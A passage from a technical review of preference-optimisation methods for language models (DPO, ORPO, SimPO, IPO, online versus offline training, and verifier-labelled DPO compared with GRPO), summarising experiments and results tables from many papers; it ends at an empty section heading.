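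The most worrying results came from training models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, the team sampled two answers from the model itself and marked refusals as better than compliance. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model was used to rank them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

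These models already refused many of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of one refusal without teaching the model that refusing is better than complying. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates above their starting level. Adding an SFT term that rewards the chosen answer also prevented refusal rates from dropping, but improved them less.

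This may also be why DPO produced much safer replies in the study by Xu and colleagues after they removed pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. Developers can often avoid the problem by choosing pairs that differ in the quality they want to teach.

DPO can do worse than make both answers less probable. In a later example from Gopalan and colleagues, it lowers the probability of the best answer and raises that of the second best. This happens at the exact minimum of the loss with unlimited data, so a better optimiser or more labels in the same proportions wouldn't prevent it.

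### ORPO and SimPO

Many variants of DPO change its loss to avoid problems like these. Two of the best known, ORPO and SimPO, both from 2024, remove the reference model, which saves memory.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines SFT and preference training in one stage. Let p(y) be the exponential of an answer's average log-probability per token, and let odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y)). The loss is

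−log p(y_c) − λ · log σ( log odds(y_c) − log odds(y_r) )

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer. If that answer becomes less probable, the total loss rises unless the second term falls enough to offset this. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the comparison.

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) aims to make the training reward match the way a model generates text. DPO rewards an answer for becoming more probable than it was under the reference model, even if it remains improbable. SimPO instead uses the average log-probability per token under the policy itself:

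−log σ( β · log π(y_c|x) / |y_c| − β · log π(y_r|x) / |y_r| − γ )

|y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by it stops longer answers from getting lower scores just because they contain more tokens. The loss also aims for a gap of at least γ between the two scores.

To see how these losses respond to displacement, take the log-probabilities from the example above and suppose the chosen answer has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 50:

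| Loss | Settings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| SimPO | β = 2, γ = 1 | 1.56 | 1.21 |
| ORPO | λ = 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.19 |

When the preferred and rejected answers both become less probable, only ORPO's loss rises, because it includes a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term. SimPO's loss can fall because it depends on the difference between the two answers' probabilities. Yang and colleagues note that SimPO also loses the link to the RLHF objective, since it has no reference model from which to measure drift.

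They compared these methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, along with their own variant, constrained preference optimisation (CPO). It keeps the DPO loss but requires the chosen answer's implicit reward to be higher by a margin that varies from pair to pair. The AlpacaEval 2 scores below are win rates adjusted for answer length:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 13.5% | 19.2% |
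| ORPO | 17.3% | 21.7% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% |

SimPO's lead over DPO is small, and the two methods' 90% confidence intervals on Arena-Hard overlap. Without the length adjustment, DPO led SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, 24.6% to 23.5%. ORPO did much worse, but the starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so the comparison did not test ORPO as a replacement for separate SFT.

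The variants differed more when the team damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers. When they used 20% of the data for this, CPO scored 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 17.2%, with a newer judge than in the table. A developer with a poor reference model may therefore gain more from changing the loss than one who starts from a good SFT model. For a good starting model, the difference between DPO and SimPO is small compared with the effect Ivison and colleagues found from changing the preference dataset.

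## Why training on fresh samples works better

Differences in network capacity can make DPO and RLHF perform differently, but DPO also improves when developers change only the answers it trains on. Lanchantin and colleagues note that in earlier work, iterative DPO did much better than offline DPO. A reward model usually labels the new pairs in iterative DPO, and developers may have trained that model on the same pairs that offline DPO uses.

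Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, explain why it is odd that training on fresh samples works better. According to the data-processing inequality from information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. A reward model is a processed version of the labellers' choices, so however many new answers it scores, the scores contain nothing about their preferences that wasn't already in the original pairs.

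They also prove that the detour through a reward model makes no difference under ideal conditions. Let r̂ be the reward model fitted to a set of preference pairs. With β at 1,

π_DPO = argmax over π of { E[r̂(x, y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref) } = π_RLHF

The theorem assumes a flexible enough policy network, exact optimisation, and a reward model that can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's log-probabilities. Under these assumptions, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning from human feedback learn the same reward, and reinforcement learning only turns it back into a policy. The theorem holds no matter how few preference pairs there are.

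### The same loss with different answers

Swamy and colleagues then tried to match these conditions in practice. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used the DPO loss in both arms, so that differences between DPO and PPO could not affect the result. They started the reward model from the same SFT model as the policy, added one linear layer, and trained it on the same human comparisons.

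The offline arm trained on those comparisons directly. In the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became the chosen and rejected answers. The team kept the other settings the same and repeated each run with three random seeds. The policy wrote all its summaries before the round of training began, so "online" here means training on the starting policy's own answers rather than on answers sampled at every step.

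GPT-4o chose the online arm's summaries more often, and their lead in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the team cut the number of human comparisons. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and worked better than a second pass over the human pairs.

### Five explanations and their tests

Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations before proposing their own. One is that answers from the current policy are useful in themselves, because training can correct the mistakes the policy makes. They reply with a theoretical argument that, given a reward model, one could in theory compute the best policy without sampling from it. But that computation would have to account for every possible answer. The argument shows that fresh samples add no information about preferences, but sampling may still be the only practical way to use the information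 in the reward model.

Offline DPO might also fail to keep the policy near the reference model, which could explain part of the gap between online and offline training. It seems unlikely to explain all of it, because the online arm beat the offline arm with the same form of regularisation, and adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO has not fully closed the gap in other work.

Training on fresh samples may work better because the extra answers make optimisation easier, just as filling in more numbers makes a Sudoku puzzle easier even if the first few already determine the solution. To test this, the team added posts from the SFT dataset, nearly tripling the amount of online training data, but the win rate barely changed. This suggests that redundant data doesn't help in general, though the first batch of fresh answers may have provided most of the benefit.

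One possible explanation is that reward models are better than policies at learning from varied data. Researchers tested this with a narrow dataset in which the SFT policy wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the better summary in each pair. Online DPO still improved the policy trained with offline DPO, so variety in the data can't be the whole explanation.

In the same experiment, online DPO only roughly matched offline DPO when it started from the SFT policy. In that case, both runs trained on the SFT policy's answers, one with labels from the reward model and the other with labels from GPT-4o. The gain appeared only when the answers came from a policy that had already changed, as one would expect if fresh samples matter in themselves.

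The tests did support the last of the five explanations, that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. The separate reward model was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, followed by a policy trained as a reward model without a reference model, and then by DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries. Swamy and colleagues accept this result but say it leaves the cause unexplained, since all three started from the same network and used the same data.

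### Judging may be simpler than producing

Their preferred explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging an answer is easier than producing a good one. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while someone walking the maze has to know which way to turn at every junction.

Suppose training needs fewer examples to learn simple rules than complicated ones. Training a reward model then tends to produce a simple reward, and the next stage only has to search policies that are optimal for a simple reward. Offline DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the preference pairs but are optimal only for complicated rewards. DPO would do equally well if it could restrict its search in the same way, but Swamy and colleagues know of no way to do this without training a reward model first.

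A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging these summaries doesn't take a large network.

They also tried two tasks where the advantage should disappear. In one, the model had to summarise each post in two words, so there was little to plan. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one point at most. In the other, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary appears in the model's summary in the same order. To judge by that standard, a reward model must have learned what the human summary says, and a model that has learned this can simply write it out. Online DPO brought no improvement, although there was still room for one, since another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

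Both results fit this explanation, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them. And if a reward model can't learn ROUGE-L well from the pairs, its labels on new answers won't help, regardless of why fresh samples are useful elsewhere.

### A good judge that cannot write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a model can learn to judge answers without becoming much better at writing correct ones. This challenges the version of the argument that expects DPO's judgement to suffer when writing is hard, because DPO trains a single network to do both. An implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the policy's total probability of answering correctly rises by a factor of at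 most exp(δ/β). If δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that finds the right answer once in a million attempts could rank answers perfectly and still find it fewer than three times in a million.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is generally hard. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to tell valid routes from invalid ones. Its implicit reward was right on 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, yet the Pythia model never produced a valid route.

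Razin and colleagues think the usual weakness of implicit rewards comes from relying too much on particular words. They tested six language models and found that the implicit reward was less robust than the separate reward model when they paraphrased or translated the answers. It did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to maths or code.

This weakens the claim that an implicit reward judges badly *because* the policy has to learn to write. It does less to weaken Swamy and colleagues' broader idea, which is about finding a good policy. The Hamiltonian experiment is a clear example of offline training that teaches a model to judge without teaching it to produce.

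### A 2026 test of the reward model's role

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) repeated the comparison on Anthropic's dialogue data, again with Pythia models and reward models that started from the same SFT model as the policy. A larger reward model provided the labels and judged the results. Iterative DPO again beat offline DPO, and the separate reward model was better than the implicit reward at estimating how strongly the judge preferred one answer to another.

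They also flipped preference labels at random to measure how easily each kind of reward could memorise noise. The implicit reward learned the random labels perfectly, while the separate reward model stayed at chance. This supports the idea that a separate reward model favours simpler rules. That model has only one output, whereas the implicit reward adds up log-probabilities over every token in the answer.

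The DP3O method uses a reward model without any fresh samples. It keeps the original pairs but replaces each all-or-nothing label with a weighted average of that label and the reward model's estimated probability. If the reward model gives the chosen answer a 60% chance of winning and the two sources have equal weight, the new target is 80%. DPO stops widening the gap between the answers once its own prediction reaches 80%.

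| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O closed half of the gap in win rate, so a reward model can help even when the policy generates no new answers. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as comparable to iterative DPO, but DP3O's win rate is still 4.7 points lower.

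Fresh samples also made mistakes in the reward model more harmful. When 30% of the preference labels were flipped, DP3O did best, with 59.6%, compared with 54.4% for iterative DPO and 49.1% for offline DPO. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, while offline DPO still reached 37.6%.

### Coverage of the possible answers

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, attribute the gap to coverage, which is how well the training answers represent those that a policy might give. Let C be the largest ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) for any answer and any policy under consideration, and let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers. They prove that the final policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to

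C · √ε

For DPO, C has to cover every possible policy, including one that always gives an answer the reference model would almost never give. For RLHF, it only has to cover policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the learned reward never exceeds R in absolute value, that divergence is at most 2R/β. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit, because a log-ratio can grow indefinitely.

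The guarantee for RLHF can still be weak. A policy with a KL divergence of only 1 from the reference model can give an answer about a tenth of the time that the reference model gives one time in a million, so the ratio of the two probabilities is nearly 100,000. The theory explains why RLHF has more protection, but doesn't predict how much better it will do in practice.

The team's method, HyPO, provides more direct evidence. It trains on the usual offline pairs with the DPO loss, but also samples answers from the current policy to estimate the KL divergence and penalise it. Nobody labels or scores these new answers. On Reddit summaries, the results were:

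| Model size | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO divergence | HyPO divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

Fresh samples can therefore help without a reward model, and DP3O's reward model helped without fresh samples. The simplicity of judging alone doesn't explain HyPO's gain. But Song and colleagues report that HyPO's win rate was below PPO's, so better control of the KL divergence isn't a complete explanation either.

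### Samples from the policy as it changes

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked when fresh samples help most. They trained reward models on artificial preferences about length, then trained policies with PPO, varying how many answers each policy generated before it was updated. Smaller batches kept the answers closer to the current policy. Every run used a reward model, so using one can't explain the differences between runs.

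When the reward favoured very short answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, fresher samples led to faster learning and better results. When it favoured answers of about average length, freshness made little difference. This makes sense if fresh samples help most when training has to move the policy a long way. A model that usually writes 200 words gives few examples of good 20-word answers at first, but once an update shifts it towards 150 words, its next samples include more 100-word answers. Old samples don't provide these intermediate steps.

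Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether the order of the samples matters. They compared online and offline training on four preference datasets, using the loss from IPO, a relative of DPO. Online training generally gave a higher win rate at the same KL divergence. They then saved every pair from an online run and used the pairs as an offline dataset. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, because the updates were the same. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared on three of the four datasets, but on Chatbot Arena the shuffled data came much closer to matching online training.

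The shuffled dataset contained the same answers with the same labels from the same reward model, which is strong evidence that neither coverage nor better labels can explain the whole gap. But a small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the samples didn't need to be exactly fresh.

Tang and colleagues also tried offline training on pairs of answers from the finished online policy, which were much better than those in the original dataset. The resulting policy was only slightly better than the SFT model. The starting policy would rarely have written such good answers, so comparing those answers may have taught it little about its own mistakes. Offline training made policies better at judging the original pairs, with 60 to 70% accuracy, but online policies wrote better answers even though their accuracy stayed near or below 50%.

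There may be a mathematical reason too. Shi and colleagues prove that with suitable sampling, reducing the online DPO loss is approximately the same as improving the RLHF objective directly. In their sampling scheme, some pairs of answers come from the current policy. In the other pairs, one answer comes from a version of the policy that exaggerates its changes since the reference model, and the other comes from a version that partly reverses them. The approximation gets worse when rewards are large or the implicit reward is inaccurate.

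*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (November 2026) stored the answers from online reinforcement learning runs on Qwen3 models, then trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate each batch in chronological order, including the wrong answers. Across four benchmarks, the copy's results differed from the original run's by only 0.2 to 1.1 points on average. The copy didn't need the rewards, because their effect was already present in how the answers changed over time. The method doesn't avoid sampling, since someone has to do the online run first.

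### Closing the gap with old answers

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that developers can sometimes do without fresh samples. Its method replaces the reference model in DPO or GRPO every few steps with the policy from the previous step. Before calculating the loss, it also limits the ratio between the current policy's and the reference model's probabilities for each token to between 0.22 and 4.48.

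They tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with answers to general instructions. Ordinary online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training. With the two changes, offline training caught up, and for GRPO it was also more than six times faster than the online version. Updating the reference model mattered most, but the limits on the ratio were needed to close the rest of the gap.

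The same reward model had scored the answers in both the online and offline data, so the original gap can't have come from only one method having a reward model. But it may not have come entirely from fresh samples either, because the ordinary online runs updated their reference model as they trained, while the offline runs kept theirs fixed.

Liu and colleagues explain their method with prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. They argue that training should weight answers by how likely people perceive them to be, and that samples from the current policy come closer to this than old data. They assumed that people perceive a language model's probabilities in the same way psychologists had found for gambles with money, but they didn't measure this. The method worked in these tests, but the results don't show that this explanation is right.

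Old answers also have to be reasonably likely under the starting model. Training on the quarter of the data with the lowest average log-probability per token gave significantly worse results than training on the rest, which is consistent with what Tajwar and Tang found. On maths problems, the team still sampled new answers, but 64 times less often than in ordinary online GRPO, and reached the same accuracy of 59.3%. Updating the reference model at every step made the maths training collapse, so they had to update it less often.

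### An experiment that could separate the explanations

These studies use different models, losses and datasets, so their partial gains can't simply be added. A better test would compare several runs on one task, with the same loss, number of updates and schedule for the reference model. As in Gao and colleagues' work, a large "gold" reward model would label the original pairs and evaluate the final policies, and a smaller one trained on those pairs would provide the scores below.

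| Answers used for training | Source of labels | If the run matches online DPO, the main cause is probably |
|---|---|---|
| The original pairs | The reward model's probabilities | Better judgement by the reward model |
| A broad, fixed set from many models | The reward model | Coverage |
| New answers from the current policy | DPO's implicit reward | Freshness |
| The online run's answers, shuffled | The reward model | Coverage or better judgement, not the order of the samples |

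Further runs should vary how hard it is to produce a good answer while keeping answer length and the starting model's success rate the same. If online training does better because judging answers is easier to learn than producing them, its lead should grow as producing them gets harder. The two-word summaries could not test this cleanly, because shortening the answers also made them easier to cover with a fixed dataset.

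## Direct preference optimisation on pairs labelled by a rule

Most of the online DPO runs above needed a reward model to label new answers. On a problem with a known answer, a program can do the labelling instead, and DPO then needs neither human judgements nor a learned reward. One round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to each problem.
2. The verifier marks each answer as correct or incorrect.
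3. The training program pairs a correct answer (chosen) with an incorrect one (rejected).
4. It updates the policy with the DPO loss.
5. The updated policy writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

If 3 of 8 answers are correct, there are 3 × 5 = 15 possible pairs, and a developer can train on any number of them. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, there are no pairs, so the policy learns nothing from that problem, as with GRPO.

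DPO and GRPO can therefore use the same problems, samples and verifier, which makes them much easier to compare than DPO and PPO with a learned reward.

### What the two losses take from eight answers

For one group, and before clipping has any effect, GRPO's gradient is

√(p(1 − p)) · [average of ∇log π over correct answers − average of ∇log π over incorrect answers]

where p is the share of correct answers. The difference between the two averages is the same as the average difference over all 15 pairs, so GRPO in effect compares every correct answer with every incorrect one. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, was early to describe GRPO as a contrast of this kind, and *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) derives the exact weight that each answer gets. With 3 of 8 correct, the factor in front is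 0.48. Each correct answer gets a third of that and each incorrect one a fifth, with a minus sign.

DPO's gradient is made of the same pairwise differences, each multiplied by β · σ(−margin). *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states as a theorem that, without clipping and with rewards of 0 or 1, the two gradients differ only in the positive weights they put on the pairs.

The weights matter a good deal, though. GRPO's weight depends on how often the policy succeeds at the problem:

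| Correct answers out of 8 | Possible pairs | GRPO's weight, √(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's weight instead shrinks as the margin grows, from β/2 at the start of training to about β/20 at a margin of 3.

Unlikelihood training also uses these pairwise differences, but without weighting, and it severely degraded the model in the original DPO experiments. GRPO does not need a margin because it samples new answers from the current policy. Once the policy stops giving a particular wrong answer, that answer no longer appears in the group, and GRPO stops lowering its probability. In a fixed dataset, the same wrong answer keeps appearing, so offline DPO needs a weight that shrinks as the policy learns to prefer the right answer.

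Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) went furthest in likening GRPO to DPO. In *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*, they argue that GRPO works because it contrasts right and wrong answers, not because a large group gives an accurate estimate of the average reward. If so, a group of two answers should be enough. When one answer is right and the other wrong, their 2-GRPO gives the right one an advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1. When both are right or both are wrong, the model learns nothing from the pair.

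Suppose the policy succeeds 37.5% of the time. A correct answer gets +1 whenever its partner is wrong, so its advantage averages 0.625. An incorrect answer gets −1 whenever its partner is correct, so its advantage averages −0.375. Dr. GRPO gives the same values to the answers in a group with 3 of 8 correct.

Wu and colleagues compared groups of 2 and 16 on five maths benchmarks. Pairs reached 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the samples and 21% of the training time. Individual results varied more. On AIME 2025, one model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 46.8% of problems within 32 tries after training with pairs and 56.4% after training with groups of 16. But a model with 7 billion parameters scored 4.6 points higher with pairs.

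Hard problems are a concern when training on pairs, because both answers will usually be wrong. If the policy succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a pair contains one right and one wrong answer about 2% of the time, while a group of 16 contains a mixture about 15% of the time. Eight pairs use as many samples as one group of 16, and they also give at least one usable pair about 15% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result, but it assumes an equal number of samples, and their main experiment used only an eighth as many for pairs as for the larger groups. In a longer run on the MATH dataset, they replaced pairs whose answers were both right or both wrong, and 2-GRPO, which trains on pairs, then outperformed the larger groups in less time.

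### Labels that are never in doubt

Preference labels can imply an infinite reward gap, which is a bigger problem for DPO when the labels come from a program than when they come from people. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 73% chance of preferring one answer implies a reward gap of 1, and a 100% chance implies an infinite gap. People disagree with one another, so their choices usually imply a finite gap, but a program that checks answers prefers the correct one every time, so its labels imply an infinite gap.

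The DPO loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, as it does in the datasets with one label per pair that Hu and colleagues described. Collecting more labels would help with those datasets, because some labellers would disagree, but rerunning a verifier only gives the same label again.

Reinforcement learning on the same verdicts has a finite target. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and the objective includes the usual KL penalty. By the formula for the best policy, the odds of success rise by a factor of exp(1/β). If the reference model gets 37.5% of its answers right, its odds are 0.6, and the targets are:

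| β | Factor on the odds | Success rate of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.99% |

In each of these policies, the implicit reward of a correct answer exceeds that of an incorrect one by exactly 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this difference gives the correct answer a 73% probability of being preferred. The verifier always labels the correct answer as preferred, so DPO continues to increase the difference beyond 1.

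With β at 0.1 the success rates hardly differ, and a developer who trusts the verifier may be happy with a target of 100%. The two objectives also differ in how they treat the correct answers. The best policy under the KL penalty keeps them in the same proportions as the reference model. The DPO loss only requires the incorrect answers in the data to become vanishingly rare, so it is just as low for a policy that always writes the same correct solution.

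Standard GRPO doesn't aim for the policies in the table either, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Mroueh shows that this changes the factor on the odds to

exp( 1 / (β · √(p(1 − p))) )

where p is the success rate in the previous round. With β at 0.5, the first round's target from a success rate of 37.5% is about 97%, and the next round's is higher still. The result assumes that each round finds the exact optimum without clipping. It suggests that ordinary GRPO is closer to DPO's "push until certain" behaviour than the plain objective would imply.

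Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced IPO (identity preference optimisation) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to handle preferences that are certain or nearly so. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the general objective behind both IPO and DPO, which is to maximise the average of some function of an answer's chance of winning, P, minus a KL penalty. DPO uses the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), which is infinite at P = 1, while IPO uses P itself, which can't exceed 1.

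The resulting loss for one pair is

( h − 1/(2τ) )²

Here h is the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's for the chosen answer, minus the same log-ratio for the rejected answer, and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. With τ at 0.25, the target for h is 2. If h reaches 3, the loss is higher than it was at 2 and training lowers h, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows.

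IPO is well suited to labels from a verifier. A correct answer always beats an incorrect one and has an even chance against another correct one. Its average chance of winning is therefore 0.5 higher than an incorrect answer's, whatever answers they are compared with, and the best policy under IPO multiplies the odds of success by exp(0.5/τ). Setting τ to half of β gives exp(1/β), the same factor as in reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward. With τ at 0.25, a success rate of 37.5% rises to 82%.

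IPO controls drift less than this suggests. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss fixes only the ratio between two answers, so likelihood displacement can still happen while h stays on target. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) is more positive, saying that the squared loss keeps the policy regularised towards the reference model, while the DPO loss doesn't. The experiments below all used some form of DPO, so they don't show how much IPO would have helped.

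### Early results on maths and science questions

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* that training on rule-labelled pairs could produce large gains in reasoning, which iterative preference training had until then improved little. They started from Llama 2 70B Chat and the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions per problem, a program compared the final answers with the answer key, and the team made 10 pairs per problem. The reference model was the model from the previous round.

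They also added an SFT term to the DPO loss, which rewards the policy for keeping the correct solution probable:

−α · log π(y_c|x) / |y_c|

with α set to 1. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and on the MATH benchmark:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the model's correct solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
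| DPO, one round | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with the SFT term, one round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| DPO with the SFT term, all rounds | 81.6% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

Training ran for four rounds on GSM8K and three on the other datasets. Generating new answers helped more than making extra pairs from the old ones. On GSM8K, doubling the pairs in the first round gave 74.8% accuracy, while a second round gave 78.0%. The gains shrank quickly, and the fourth round added only half a point. On ARC, the number of pairs also fell from about 20,000 to 5,000, because the model gave too few wrong answers.

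ARC is multiple choice, usually with four options, so about a quarter of random guesses count as correct. Some of the "chosen" reasoning must therefore have been bad, but the model improved anyway.

Plain DPO did no better than the untrained model on MATH. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues found that the log-probability of the correct solutions fell during plain DPO and rose when they added the SFT term, and they concluded that the term was essential. The fall is the likelihood displacement described earlier, and starting from an SFT model did not prevent it.

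Later work doesn't support adding the SFT term as a general rule. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that it made results worse, and suggests that it helps mainly when the starting model is badly underfitted. Llama 2, with 12.5% on MATH, may well have been such a model. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw no benefit. In their runs, the log-probability of correct answers did not fall much even without the term, so it had little to correct.

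### Online DPO against GRPO at Meta

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta and New York University ran the most useful direct comparison of the two losses. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied s, the number of updates between weight copies.

The maths data consisted of about 261,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection. It excluded proofs, which are hard to check, multiple-choice questions, which reward guessing, and synthetic problems, whose answer keys may be wrong. The verifier was Math-Verify, an open-source program that accepts different ways of writing the same number. For each problem, DPO trained on one correct and one incorrect answer chosen at random.

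| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO gets a little over half of the improvement on MATH500. The other four methods are too close to rank, since the standard errors are above one point. Those errors come from sampling 50 answers to each problem, so they don't include variation between training runs. Still, copying the weights only once in a hundred updates seems not to have hurt performance.

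Online DPO and GRPO gave such similar results on maths because the team updated DPO's reference model along with the generating model in the semi-online and online maths runs. At s = 1, the reference model is therefore the current policy at every step, so both implicit rewards and the margin between them are zero, and DPO's weight is always one half. The update then simply contrasts a correct answer with an incorrect one, as 2-GRPO does. β only scales the update, and nothing ties the policy to the model it started from.

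The moving reference model also complicates the comparison with offline DPO, which kept its reference fixed. *Humanline*, by Liu and colleagues, suggests that this difference alone could account for part of the gap.

The chat experiments don't have this problem, because there every run kept the original reference model. The team used prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and a reward model called Athene-RM-8B. DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. The column headings in the paper's table of results are in the wrong order, as scores repeated in a later table make clear. With the headings corrected, the results are:

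| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

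Averaged over the two judges, online DPO scored about 58% higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval and 44% higher on Arena-Hard. (The paper gives 56.6% and 45.6%, which follow from the misplaced headings.) Online DPO beat GRPO in three of the four columns. These chat results are better evidence for the DPO loss itself than the maths results are, though the rewards here are learned. They also show that fresh samples help a lot when the reference model stays fixed. Answers could not be as stale in chat as in maths, because s = 100, which had worked for maths, was too unstable.

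Lanchantin and colleagues also tried using more of the pairs in each group of maths answers. Their GroupDPO averages the DPO loss over every correct–incorrect pair, which means all 15 in the example above. It did about as well as using one random pair, and so did a mixture of GroupDPO and GRPO. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' argument for small groups, but GRPO itself did better with somewhat larger groups here. Its MATH500 score was 55.7% with 4 answers per problem, 58.1% with 8 and 57.6% with 12.

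### Collapses in length and variety

Early in training on maths, the model's short answers were more likely to be correct than its long ones, so the chosen answers tended to be short. In some runs where the team kept the reference model fixed and trained faster, the policy learned this preference too strongly. Its answers became extremely short and its validation reward dropped. In stable runs, the answers gradually grew longer.

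In chat, answers drifted longer instead, because the reward model gave long answers higher scores. The team therefore chose the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted reward. This makes the final scores more trustworthy but doesn't stop the policy from learning the bias.

The policy's output also became less varied in the maths runs. The entropy of its next-token distribution, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, fell sharply under both DPO and GRPO. The team measured no such drop in offline DPO, but could have missed one because it measured entropy on answers in the training data, which never include an offline run's own answers. Entropy fell less in chat, perhaps because a reward model gives graded scores and chat prompts have no single right answer.

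The team tried adding an entropy reward at several strengths, but none reliably kept entropy stable. The losses do little to preserve variety, since neither rewards a second way of solving the problem. Lower entropy isn't necessarily bad for a user who wants one correct answer, but the policy needs a mixture of right and wrong answers to keep learning.

Many runs also diverged suddenly. Raising Adam's epsilon, a small constant in the optimiser that damps updates when gradients are tiny, made this less common. Online DPO therefore loses some of the simplicity that made people choose DPO.

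### One run with both kinds of reward

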